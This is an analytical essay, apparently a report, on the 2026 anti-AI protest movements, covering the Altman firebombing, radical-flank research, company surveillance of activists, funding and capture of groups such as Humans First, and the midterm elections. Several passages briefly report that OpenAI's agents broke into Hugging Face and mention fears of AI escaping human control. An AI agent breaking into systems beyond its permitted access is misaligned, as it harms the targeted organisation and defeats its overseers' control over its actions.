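None of this shows that either group encouraged or helped him. Both condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, whose president said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). It isn't certain that he acted alone. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search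 For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a plot, and even a real accomplice would not make the attack the work of a movement.

Critics of the pause groups argue that their message radicalizes people even if nobody in the groups supports violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalize young, anxious followers who are looking for purpose. Weiss-Blatt considered the lockdown at OpenAI five months earlier one of the warning signs.

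This charge is plausible, and the suspect's reported writings about "our impending extinction" fit it. But the 73% of US adults who shared that concern in Quinnipiac's poll amount to roughly 190 million people, and prosecutors accuse one of them of trying to kill an AI executive over it. Warnings about AI, like warnings about abortion, climate change or immigration, can increase the small risk of violence without making any one listener likely to commit it. If that were enough reason to stop speaking, nobody could warn the public about grave dangers. A fairer test is whether speakers tell people how to act on their fear, and PauseAI's leaders tell them to write to a legislator.

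AI executives have used the same language themselves. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted in response that in 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers," but softened the complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks.

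PauseAI argues that peaceful organizations prevent violence, because frightened people who have no movement to join end up alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, advises engaging with such groups, because ignoring their concerns feeds resentment. He cites the Luddites, who turned to violence after years of failed petitions.

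The case of Moreno-Gama is mixed evidence for PauseAI's argument. He had found two peaceful movements. One warned him over a message, and the other told him that talk of violence would get him banned. The groups needed these rules, which kept threats off the forums, but the rules may also have led him to keep his thoughts to himself when someone might still have talked to him. The benefits of peaceful organizing are much harder to see than its failures, because nobody can count the people whom a march or a meeting with a legislator has calmed down.

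### Does a radical flank help or hurt the moderates?

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of outside donations to seven civil rights organizations in the United States from 1957 to 1970. Donations rose as some Black activists became more militant, although many people had expected a "white backlash." Much of the new money went from white donors to moderate organizations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The militants may have frightened donors into supporting the moderates, but donations might have grown anyway as civil rights became the country's leading domestic issue. Foundation giving is also weak evidence of what ordinary voters thought.

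Experiments can separate these explanations. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and demands were each varied between moderate and radical. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone had no such effect. If this holds for AI, people who want to abolish modern technology won't increase support for PauseAI unless they also use radical tactics.

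Other experiments suggest that a peaceful group does not always benefit from a violent one. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarizes two that used invented news stories. In the first, 485 British participants read about a campaign for more plant-based food at a university. The peaceful group won more support when a second group's protest injured a security guard than when both groups were peaceful. In the second, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking in Utah, and the peaceful group showed no significant overall gain from the presence of a violent group. The violent group lost support among sympathizers when readers could compare it with a peaceful one. The American story described the two groups as formerly united, which may have made it harder to like one and dislike the other.

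Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterward. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil over that period also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

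The survey had no comparison group that missed the blockade, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. Someone who followed the news more closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. The effect also looks small in the lab's own data. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness therefore accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in that support, or a third of it. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil also went with slightly lower support for climate policies, though not significantly. There were weak signs of polarization, with skeptics becoming a little more hostile to such policies and supporters a little more favorable.

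In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters took extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In five of the six, people also supported the movement's cause less. These effects were largely the same whatever participants had thought about the issue beforehand. People reacted this way because they considered the actions immoral and identified less with the movement. The researchers called this the activist's dilemma, because extreme actions also attract publicity.

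Omar Wasow (2020) compared election results in American counties near and far from Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Democratic presidential candidates won 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote in counties close to nonviolent protests. To measure the effect of violent protest, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. People riot less in the rain, and rain in April should not otherwise affect a vote in November, so comparing wet and dry places can isolate the effect of the riots. Wasow estimated that the riots moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide the election for Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and one storm can cover many neighboring counties, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties.

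Riots don't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that people who lived near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more willing to vote for spending on public schools.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by what they measured.

| Outcome | Effect of radical or violent protest |
|---|---|
| Donations to moderate groups, or their popularity | Up in Haines's study, in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, in the British food experiment and, slightly, in the Just Stop Oil survey; no clear change in the American fracking experiment |
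| Support for the whole movement or its cause | Down in Feinberg and colleagues' experiments; no clear change in the Just Stop Oil survey |
| Votes | Toward the movement's opponents in 1968; toward school spending in Los Angeles after 1992 |

A moderate group can become more popular while its cause does not. This helps the group raise money but may hurt its bill in Congress.

Whether radicals help moderates also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Participants in an experiment read exactly which group did what, but after the attack on Altman, news readers saw PauseAI's name beside a photograph of the suspect, and "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" are easy to confuse. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the group had been "really smeared." Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, was more hopeful in Duffy's article, saying that radical outbursts have historically made moderates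 more credible and that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage. But the suspect led no faction that moderates could offer an alternative to, and nobody could negotiate with him.

Most of this research covers protests on highways and against paintings, which are less extreme than violence against people. The British food experiment included an injury and the peaceful group still gained, but its readers knew that the story concerned a university canteen. A real killing brings funerals, trials and police investigations, which a short invented article can't reproduce. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns against governments since 1900 and found that an armed group fighting alongside had no consistent effect on whether the campaign succeeded, though it tended to reduce participation. Parents, for example, are less likely to bring children to a march if they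 expect trouble. This matters a great deal to a group like PauseAI, which wants large turnouts.

The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing in San Francisco in April 2026 did the movement no visible damage. Opposition to local data centers was higher in July than in March, and PauseAI's marches in Britain grew. Nobody can say whether either would have grown faster without the attacks. The attacks killed no one, and the public might react very differently to a murder.

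### Executive security and the monitoring of activists

AI companies were taking precautions before the attacks. According to Duffy, OpenAI had long encouraged employees to take off their badges before leaving the office. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone is escalating. The Journal found that Anthropic's security team had already been tracking several people involved in incidents it reported to police.

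In September the journalist Daniel Boguslaw argued in The American Prospect that this work had grown into "an extensive monitoring system" aimed at activists. He cited an August advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime, activism and governments that target AI companies. Most of his other evidence came from a 2025 podcast with Anthropic's security staff. One of them, Keon Ellison, described an executive's visit to a major city during which protest organizers moved their start time forward. Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, gave Anthropic's staff about an hour's warning, and they took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A colleague said the aim was to make security "proactive and predictive and preventative."

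Anthropic did not answer the Prospect's request for comment, so its side has to come from these public remarks. They describe the ordinary protection that other large companies and politicians use. Since someone firebombed a rival's home, an AI company that ignored warning signs would be failing its staff. Knowing when a public protest begins is different from spying on the protesters.

Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) found no evidence that Anthropic can predict who will commit a crime, that it investigated individual protesters at the event Ellison described, or that it used its chatbot Claude to follow them. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using its products for predictive policing or for tracking people's location without consent, but critics can still ask whether the company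 holds its own security team to the same standard.

They object most to the word "activism" appearing in a list that also contains terrorism. Some activism does create security problems, such as blocked doors. But the advertisement doesn't distinguish between someone who threatens an engineer and someone who organizes a legal march, and a company that keeps files on march organizers may discourage people from marching. In 2017 The Intercept published leaked documents from TigerSwan, a security firm working for the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The firm had compared the pipeline's opponents to jihadist fighters, though most of them had been protesting peacefully.

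A second objection concerns AI companies reporting users to police over what they type. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* retells a case that The San Francisco Standard uncovered. Anthropic told police that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." The company cited its own policy and would not give police the messages, so officers could not judge for themselves how serious he was. Police made no arrest, and the man told the Standard that he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, which could face heavy liability if it stayed silent and someone died. But the same liability gives AI companies a reason to report people who pose no danger, and Goldman expects the pressure to report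 users to grow as the public comes to dislike these companies more.

Anthropic could answer part of the criticism by publishing what gets a person onto its list, whether attending a lawful protest ever counts toward that, and how long it keeps the record. This could also make activists more willing to report threats. In 2025 Stop AI reported its own co-founder and warned about a possible attack on OpenAI, but activists may hesitate to make such a report to a company they believe is keeping files on them.

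## Who tries to capture these movements, and do they succeed?

AI companies paid for the American Federation of Teachers' training academy, and the union's president later took up warnings of human extinction. If the companies hoped to buy the union's silence, they failed. Neither a payment nor an alliance shows that an outsider has captured a movement. A better test is whether the movement's demands or leaders have changed to suit a funder, a party or an industry, against the wishes of its members.

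The political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes how the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, may have captured the NAACP, the civil rights organization it funded. In the 1920s, a central NAACP campaign was against lynching. The Garland Fund cared more about labor and education, and the NAACP turned toward lawsuits over segregated schools. Those lawsuits led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, so a captured movement can still win a major victory. But in Francis's account, the fight against racial violence suffered because of the change. The NAACP's leaders may also have decided for themselves that schools were the better fight, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a movement has been captured.

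Groups without members are even harder to capture. The Future of Life Institute has staff and donors but no voting members, so nobody can turn it against its membership, though it also can't claim to speak for one.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An outsider can also profit from a movement without changing it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that laws closing liquor stores on Sundays had two kinds of supporters. Baptists thought selling liquor on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked having no legal competition for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly give them money.

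Clean air rules worked in a similar way. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur western coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests, whose coal was high in sulfur, wanted to take away the western mines' advantage. The environmentalists got their rule, but its form made clean air more expensive than necessary.

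The details of an AI rule may therefore be a better guide to who benefits than the list of its supporters. Record labels and illustrators both want AI companies to pay for training data, but a licensing market mostly pays the labels. Requiring expensive safety tests would please many people who fear AI, but it might also give a large company that already runs such tests an advantage over a start-up that doesn't.

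### What happened to the Tea Party

The Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in the United States in 2009, is a useful comparison because people argued from the start over whether it was real. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed members and attended local meetings for their 2012 book. They found about a thousand local groups, run mostly by older, middle-class volunteers. The movement also had national organizations with wealthy backers, such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, and support from conservative media, above all Fox News, which promoted the first big rallies in advance. The volunteers were genuine, but they did not choose the people who spoke for them on television.

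Local Tea Party members generally defended Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older people, as benefits that workers had earned, while the national organizations wanted to cut or privatize them. In April 2011 House Republicans, many of them elected with Tea Party support, voted for a budget that would have replaced traditional Medicare with payments toward private insurance. In a McClatchy-Marist poll that month, 70% of Tea Party supporters opposed cutting Medicare and Medicaid.

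By the capture test, the funders took over the movement's name and many of its politicians but didn't change its members' minds. In 2016 Donald Trump won over many of the same voters while promising to leave Social Security and Medicare alone.

### Who founded Humans First, and who pays for it?

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, used to chair the organization behind the Tea Party Express bus tours. She helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, she compared the fight over data centers to the early Tea Party. Her critics make the same comparison and call Humans First "astroturf," meaning a fake grassroots group.

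They are right that it didn't start with ordinary citizens. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces it to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit known for a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, says he began discussing the idea with the center's leaders in the summer of 2025. One of those leaders and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) calls Kremer a co-founder, but Transformer reports that the organizers recruited her that winter to reach conservatives.

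The center also lent the group its first money. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she wouldn't say how large it was. By early 2024 the center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That foundation's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has also invested in Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the center for several years. That could be true even though his earlier grants helped build the center. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so its reporters had little reason to exaggerate the connection.

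Humans First had a left wing and a right wing when it held its first public events in March 2026. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes nearly 75 New Yorkers, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, meeting at a church to talk about AI and billionaires. At the time, the group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. During the meeting, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that called the group a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Schachtel repeated the charge in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*.

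A month after the New York meeting, Humans First became an organization for conservatives, led by Kremer. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. Kremer says the left and right operate too differently to share one group. Transformer concludes that the attacks from people close to Trump seem to have mattered a great deal.

This is the closest Humans First comes to meeting the test. Its leaders and its identity changed, partly to satisfy critics on one side, and one of the people who helped start it objected. But if the Republican Party captured Humans First, the party has benefited little. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any access to the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Kremer belongs to the Republican National Committee, yet in September she led a bus tour against data centers through states with close midterm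 races. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) reports that the tour made things harder for Republican candidates.

There is better evidence that the founders' agenda survived the change of leaders. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that in May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter organized by Humans First that asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists people from the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI among the signers. Safety groups wanted such tests before Kremer joined, but conservatives weren't necessarily tricked into wanting them. Kremer cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, in which 77% of Republicans wanted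 guardrails on AI.

The group's demands only partly overlap with those of local data center opponents. The table draws on Reuters' interviews with local organizers, a Humans First web page, and the platform described in Gold (2026), *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

| Subject | Humans First | Local opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping construction | No national moratorium; each community may fight for its own interests | Some want terms, many want to stop a project, and some want a local ban or moratorium |
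| Terms for building | Transparency, a fair deal, protection of local resources | Transparency, environmental protection, union jobs, penalties for broken promises |
| AI models | Government testing before release | Seldom a demand |
| Foreign policy | Export controls and visa restrictions | Not among the demands Reuters reported |

Most local protesters barely know Humans First. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize a July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, told Transformer that she had learned only that day about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally. The other protesters Transformer interviewed knew little beyond the group's name. Humans First had invited local groups to sign up for its day of protest, and they came with their own complaints. Some events drew only about a dozen people, including those in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, Reuters reported.

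A national group this loosely connected to local protesters can't easily change what they want, but it can misrepresent their views, as the Tea Party's national organizations did. If legislators assume that Humans First speaks for data center opponents, they will hear that those opponents don't want a moratorium, when many do.

### Parties courting the same voters

Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing." All four had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles. The organizations behind it include PauseAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. According to an account published by the Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute brought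 union representatives, church leaders and Trump supporters together in New Orleans to work on the declaration. It stresses concentrated power and the well-being of children and families. Signing it didn't require SAG-AFTRA to drop its demand for pay or PauseAI to drop its demand for a pause.

Democrats are competing for the issue too. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Senator Chris Murphy says that the AI industry "controls this White House." Former Obama and Biden officials have founded the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left position on AI before the 2028 election, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). The forum will start with listening sessions around the country. It could use them to bring local complaints to Washington, or it could replace those complaints with milder demands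 that suit a presidential candidate.

When a party absorbs a movement, the movement's supporters usually stop protesting once their side is in power. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed demonstrators against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and found that Democrats largely stopped coming after Barack Obama's election in 2008, although both wars continued. AI's critics have not yet stopped. In New York they kept pressing Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, after she ordered a pause on data center permits. According to Axios, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez took the campaign for a stricter law into Republican parts of the state. Kremer's group, which is loyal to Trump, publicly opposes his support for data centers. A harder test begins in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

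### Money from AI companies

The industry has put most of its money into defeating its critics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Most of its starting money reportedly came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million each, according to Brookings. Build American AI, a nonprofit in the same network, is spending tens of millions of dollars to improve voters' opinion of data centers. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes one of the nonprofit's posts: "Data centers are not evil."

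AI company money has also gone to supporters of regulation. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for safety rules and stronger oversight, said in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action is tied to three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

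Anthropic's position fits Yandle's theory of regulation. The company says it wants rules because AI is dangerous, but it would also gain if the law made its rivals pay for testing that it already does. Both motives can be real, and Public First Action may want the same rules for its own reasons. There is no sign that the group dropped a demand to please Anthropic. But because it relies on Anthropic for a quarter of its money, it is unlikely to start calling for the company to stop training models.

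Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Public First Action's legal form lets it keep many of its donors secret, while Leading the Future names all of its donors. Build American AI doesn't have to report its donors either. A campaign that accuses the industry of buying influence in secret weakens its case by hiding its own backers.

### Is the panic "manufactured"?

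In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), Leslie Eastman, who writes for a conservative legal blog, mocks a September march outside OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. The T-shirts and robots show that someone had a budget, but not that the marchers were insincere. Eastman also calls the marchers "a small but vocal contingent," so the money had not bought a large crowd.

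Other claims of capture rest on a group's choice of web tools, which is weak evidence of who controls its demands. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accuses Humans First of using a left-wing network to set up its protests, and another conservative critic objected that the group raised money through a progressive platform.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, makes a larger claim. It calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years on political causes, grants and lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner. That total seems to include much spending unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving, for example, also funds malaria prevention and animal welfare.

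Donors can influence a movement without controlling any group in it. In 1986 the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants to the Black civil rights movement. They found that the money mostly followed protest instead of causing it, and that much of it went to professional organizations, which grew. Groups that relied on volunteers and disruption did not get the same help. Jenkins and Eckert called this channeling.

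Something similar may be happening with AI. Public First Action has raised more than 130 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. The Future of Life Institute, which supports a pause, also has a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Legislators will therefore probably hear much more about testing and transparency than about a pause, even if no group has changed its position.

Fake supporters are a newer worry, because AI can write thousands of different letters to a legislator in minutes. But people faked public support on a large scale before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, supporting repeal,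 and one college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

So far there is little evidence that fake accounts are driving the opposition to AI, but accusing opponents of fakery is now easy. Transformer reported that after a July protest, a Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First's photographs of the crowd were AI-generated. This gives an advantage to groups whose supporters turn up in person, for example at a county board hearing, where officials can see that they are real.

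### Do AI companies profit from fear?

AI companies might also benefit from the movement without funding it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that public fear of AI has become a moral panic that serves the companies. The term "moral panic" comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied British reactions to youth gangs. In his model, the press exaggerates a minor incident, politicians and experts condemn a group of outcasts, and the new controls outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think this pattern is reversed with AI, because many of the people raising the alarm run the companies that build AI.

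In their account, an executive who says a product could end civilization is also telling investors how powerful it is. Arguments about a future AI escaping human control draw attention away from power bills, pollution, working conditions and copied art. Fear can also be used to justify licensing rules so expensive that only the biggest companies can comply. Talk of "rogue" AI hides the people responsible. They say that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, such talk made OpenAI's security failures seem like quirks of the machine.

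Fears of extinction don't seem to have crowded out complaints about AI's present harms, which grew as those fears spread. American copyright suits against AI companies more than doubled in under a year, and opposition to local data centers grew. Complaints might have grown faster without the extinction debate, but it doesn't seem to have distracted the people opposing data centers at county hearings. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention moratoriums and copyright suits as reactions to real harms.

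Fear of catastrophe has also led people to use ordinary law. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies under a California law against unfair business practices, seeking to freeze new models. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state of California sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's suit raises the question of corporate responsibility, which Luccioni and LaCroix expected talk of rogue agents to obscure. Both suits are at an early stage, and the companies may win them.

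Alarm can also cost companies sales. Transformer reports that the Trump administration, which had favored a hands-off policy, has put export controls on AI models it considers dangerous. The industry's investors are also paying Build American AI to calm voters, which they would not do if public fear were simply good for business. Luccioni and LaCroix could answer that companies want to impress investors and reassure voters, and can profit from both kinds of message.

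As they acknowledge, their point about licensing depends on how legislators write the rules. Europe's rules on genetically modified crops probably did favor large firms. But an AI rule can apply only to models above a certain size. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which left small developers unaffected.

The argument also can't show that the fear is exaggerated, because a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Luccioni and LaCroix call the extinction risk inflated but don't estimate it. Some of their evidence that AI falls short of its promises is old, such as a study in which programmers worked 19% more slowly when they used AI tools from early 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, has no commercial AI product to sell.

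Their advice to name the specific technology is more convincing. A placard against "AI" might refer to a chatbot, a drone or a camera, and no single law can cover all of them well. People who object to a data center don't have this problem, because they oppose a specific building.

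## Do these movements help or hurt careful AI governance?

Careful AI governance means evidence-based rules that target identified risks and that officials can enforce and later correct. A movement can win without getting such rules, as residents do when a developer gives up on a project, so it matters what a movement wins.

### What have challenges to AI won?

To find patterns across many kinds of dispute, Pi and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest," "strike" and "lawsuit," which returned 296 entries, then added cases from the news and two earlier academic reviews. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had put a specific demand to an identifiable company or public body, which excluded manifestos and general complaints online. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer taught them anything.

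This method finds varied, well-documented disputes but misses challenges that no journalist or court recorded. Many of those presumably failed, so the results don't provide a reliable success rate. The counts below come from the study's case list, and a case can appear in more than one row.

| Level of outcome | What the challengers got | Cases (of 43) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Money or restored benefits for the people harmed | 7 | Air Canada compensated a customer whom its chatbot had misled |
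| System | The organization fixed or dropped the system | 21 | Britain dropped an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40% of A-level exam grades |
| Structural | A new law, policy or practice | 15 | The US Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes |
| Minimal or unresolved | Nothing of substance yet | 13 | The 2023 open letter asking for a pause |

Challengers won fastest when the harm was immediate, it was clear who had caused it, and the organization had an alternative it could easily adopt. In August 2020 the British government could replace the exam algorithm within days because teachers had already graded their students. By contrast, the pause letter and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic concerned a harm that had not happened and asked companies to stop their main business. For cases like these, Pi and colleagues suggest gathering evidence and winning procedural rights before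 demanding that anyone withdraw a system.

Companies and public bodies usually resisted, in six ways. Some denied responsibility. Workday, for example, argued that it only supplied hiring software and that employers made the decisions. Some denied or played down the harm. The robotaxi company Cruise did not mention in its first report to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Others disputed anyone's right to challenge them, praised the algorithm as fairer than people, or kept its workings secret. Others made small concessions and delayed larger changes.

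In 2012 disabled people sued Idaho's health department over a formula that set their Medicaid budgets, which the state called a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that nobody could fairly contest a cut without seeing how the state had calculated it. This led to a 2017 settlement in which the state agreed to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the department in contempt for failing to do so.

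### Who blocked federal preemption?

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the fight over federal preemption of state AI rules has largely decided which rules exist.

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing them, in the Republican budget bill | State officials from both parties, Steve Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
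| November to December 2025 | A similar measure in the defense bill | Religious leaders, state legislators | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | President Trump's order telling officials to challenge state laws | Privacy advocates, among others | State laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, in a draft House bill | House Democrats, unions, consumer advocates | Not law by early December 2026 |

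Senator Blackburn, a Republican, helped end the first attempt to ban state AI laws by backing out of a compromise. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a shorter ban with exceptions for laws such as Tennessee's on AI copies of musicians' voices, then abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes the defeat to popular anger that reached senators through Bannon and Blackburn, and thinks PauseAI's part was tiny compared with Bannon's.

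During the second attempt at preemption, an Institute for Family Studies poll found that Americans opposed adding it to the defense bill by three to one, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. The institute had taken a side, but the margin was wide. Trump then turned to an executive order, which can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has since contested every federal move toward preemption.

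Supporters of preemption make a serious argument that a company selling the same model everywhere may have to satisfy fifty legislatures, some of which know little about the technology. After California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in 2025, a software trade group said that Congress should set one national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Opponents could answer in 2025 that Congress was offering no framework, so a ban on state laws would have left a gap.

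That answer was weaker by June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. SB 53 requires no outside audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Defeating the freeze protected the state laws, but it may also have prevented the country's first compulsory audits of frontier developers, at least until the new Congress meets.

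### Did AI decide the November 2026 elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races still open. The wave was broad enough that Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Many Republicans would probably have lost regardless of their views on AI.

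Super PACs favoring safety rules or limits on the AI industry's power had spent $44.4 million by November 6, compared with $27.9 million by those favoring the industry, according to Gage (2026), *The AI factions*. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto and AI industries' super PACs won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. In the costliest defeat, Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who had benefited from $4.5 million in AI money, lost to Annie Andrews, a doctor whose ads called the senator "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

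The critics' record looks better at first glance. By Gage's count, two of their groups targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the day after the election had pro-AI records. But White's objection to the industry's winning record applies here too, because a Democratic wave beats many Republicans regardless of who campaigns against them. The Newsweek figure would be more informative alongside the share of House Republicans who kept their seats and had similar records.

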